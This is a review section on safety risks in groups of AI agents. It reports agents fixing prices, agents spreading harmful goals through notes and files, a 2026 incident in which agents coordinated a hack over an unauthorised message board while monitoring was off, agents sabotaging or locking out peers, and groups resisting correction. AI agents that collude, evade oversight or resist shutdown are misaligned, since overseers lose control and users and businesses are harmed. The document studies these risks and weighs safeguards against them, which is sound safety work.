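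In Anthropic's market experiments, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same amount, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A market cannot easily do without public prices, so to stop price-fixing the designer would also have had to change the incentives or the pricing rules.

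Agents can also influence later agents through stored notes. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in tests, using a second model to audit the agents cut the spread of harmful goals from 71% to 34%. Removing the agents' memory cut it to 11%. Some spread remained because agents passed the goals on through ordinary files.

The same difficulty has arisen on a larger scale outside the laboratory. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have worked separately used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI cleared the original board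 without noticing what it was, and that the agents eventually set up another. Clearing the board was an accidental intervention, not a controlled test, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring for those evaluations.

Some agents gave their peers' actions as a reason to continue, which resembles the conformity in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments. Anderson cautions that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the strength of the group's influence is unclear. The account is also incomplete, and *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) treats it as partial evidence because OpenAI controlled the underlying records and automated analysis may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was. METR and Redwood Research state, however, that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from exceptions marked in the report.

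### Emergence or imitation?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the letter game shows self-organisation. The models' training data probably includes research on such games, so the agents may be repeating what that research says people do. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most identified it as a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice, though fewer could predict how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation trims an agent's list of words after each match, which would make agreement trivial.

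In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that following the advice to repeat a success would leave a group divided, because different pairs first succeed with different letters. When asked, every model they tested assumed that it faced one opponent rather than a population. Knowledge of the game also would not explain why M beats Q, or why agents give up an established letter when a minority uses another.

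The reply is convincing about the biases and reversals but less convincing about agreement, because very simple programs with no training also reach agreement in this game. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of anything special about language models, though it is still self-organisation.

Identical models are a separate problem, because copies of one model may act alike without influencing one another. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a software project, 18 gave their separate lines of work the same name, "mvp-game-loop". To rule this out as the cause of a group pattern, researchers need to know what the agents do alone. Flint Ashery and colleagues recorded thousands of first choices by agents with no memory. Riedl shifted the agents' guesses in time, which preserved each agent's own pattern but removed its alignment with the others, and compared the results with the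 real data. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that claims of emergence should generally have to pass tests of this kind.

The wording of the prompt could also produce a pattern, so Flint Ashery and colleagues shuffled the order of the letters for every agent at every meeting and tried other labels and prompts. Neither these experiments nor the later ones on tipping mixed different models in one group, so the measured thresholds may not hold in a market where agents from several companies meet.

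The origin of a behaviour matters less to someone trying to control a group than to a scientist. Price-fixing costs customers the same whether the agents worked it out or remembered it from a textbook. But the origin does affect prediction, because a remembered pattern may disappear in an unfamiliar situation. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a completely new game, although they doubt that this is practical. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models "still unreliable", but that criticism applies mainly when the agents stand in for people, whereas here the agents are themselves the systems that someone has to control.

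### Safeguards for agent economies

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents with compatible goals get in one another's way. In *conflict*, their goals are incompatible. In *collusion*, they cooperate when they should not, as when sellers fix prices. The distinction matters because a safeguard against one failure can worsen another. For example, cutting communication may hinder collusion, but it also makes it harder for agents to avoid collisions or settle disputes.

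*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the more distant possibility that AGI could first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, where no agent has general ability alone. Tests of single agents would miss this "patchwork AGI". The paper proposes confining agents to *sandbox economies*, where they trade with one another under designed market rules, with records, reputations and oversight.

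*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes economies of AI agents by their *permeability*, or how freely transactions can pass between them and the human economy. If agents can trade only with one another, a crash in their economy would do people little harm, but the agents would also do little useful work. The paper suggests that higher-risk sectors might test agents in a sealed economy first. It predicts that, without deliberate design, a vast and permeable agent economy will arise.

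Most of these safeguards remain proposals, although experiments and events have tested parts of some of them:

| Safeguard | What it targets | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded environments | Instability that spreads to the human economy | Proposed for whole economies; separate sandboxes failed to keep OpenAI's agents apart |
| Identity, records and reputation | Deception, and harm that nobody can trace | Proposed; auditing by a model roughly halved the spread of harmful goals in one experiment |
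| Limits on interaction | Collusion and the spread of harmful ideas | Tested in small groups, with mixed results |
| Circuit breakers | Rapid chain reactions | Used in financial markets; only proposed for agent economies |
| Human review | Conflicts and patterns that agents do not resolve | Proposed; some agents asked for it in one experiment |

A bounded environment needs to enclose every route by which agents can affect one another, including shared files and public listings. Records are useful only if someone reads them in time and can tell which agent did what. Reputation gives agents a reason not to cheat, since a cheating agent would lose future business, but it works only if agents have secure identities and cannot start again under new names.

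Limits on interaction could also cover how often agents act. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Many automated their requests, some sending up to 30 per second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. A cap on requests per agent would address this directly, though Anthropic did not report testing one. Anthropic suggested a forum where agents could agree on rules, which might help with overcrowding but would give colluding sellers another place to coordinate.

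Circuit breakers may be harder to design for copies of one model than for human traders, because identical agents could all reach the same conclusion and strengthen the magnet effect. A halt also depends on the agents accepting it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that agents that would each accept human correction can resist it as a group. Testing the stop button on one agent at a time would not reveal this resistance.

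Human review is the slowest safeguard, so it works best when agents stop and ask for it. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. But more capable models were not always more peaceful, and some locked the others out before negotiating.

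Review by other agents would be faster, but it works badly if the reviewers confer too soon. In *POIROT* (2026), agents tried to identify which member of their group had caused a failure. When they read one another's assessments before voting, they converged on the most conspicuous suspect. On one task, sharing assessments changed about half of the verdicts from right to wrong and corrected none. Reviewers should therefore commit to a judgement before they see anyone else's. Anderson adds that reviewers should run on different models from the agents they watch, preferably from a different family, so that one flaw does not affect both.

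*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework, prepared for the Australian government, on agents that work across organisational boundaries. No single company can change the prompts of all such agents, read all their records or stop the whole group, so the organisations would have to agree beforehand on who may halt which agents.
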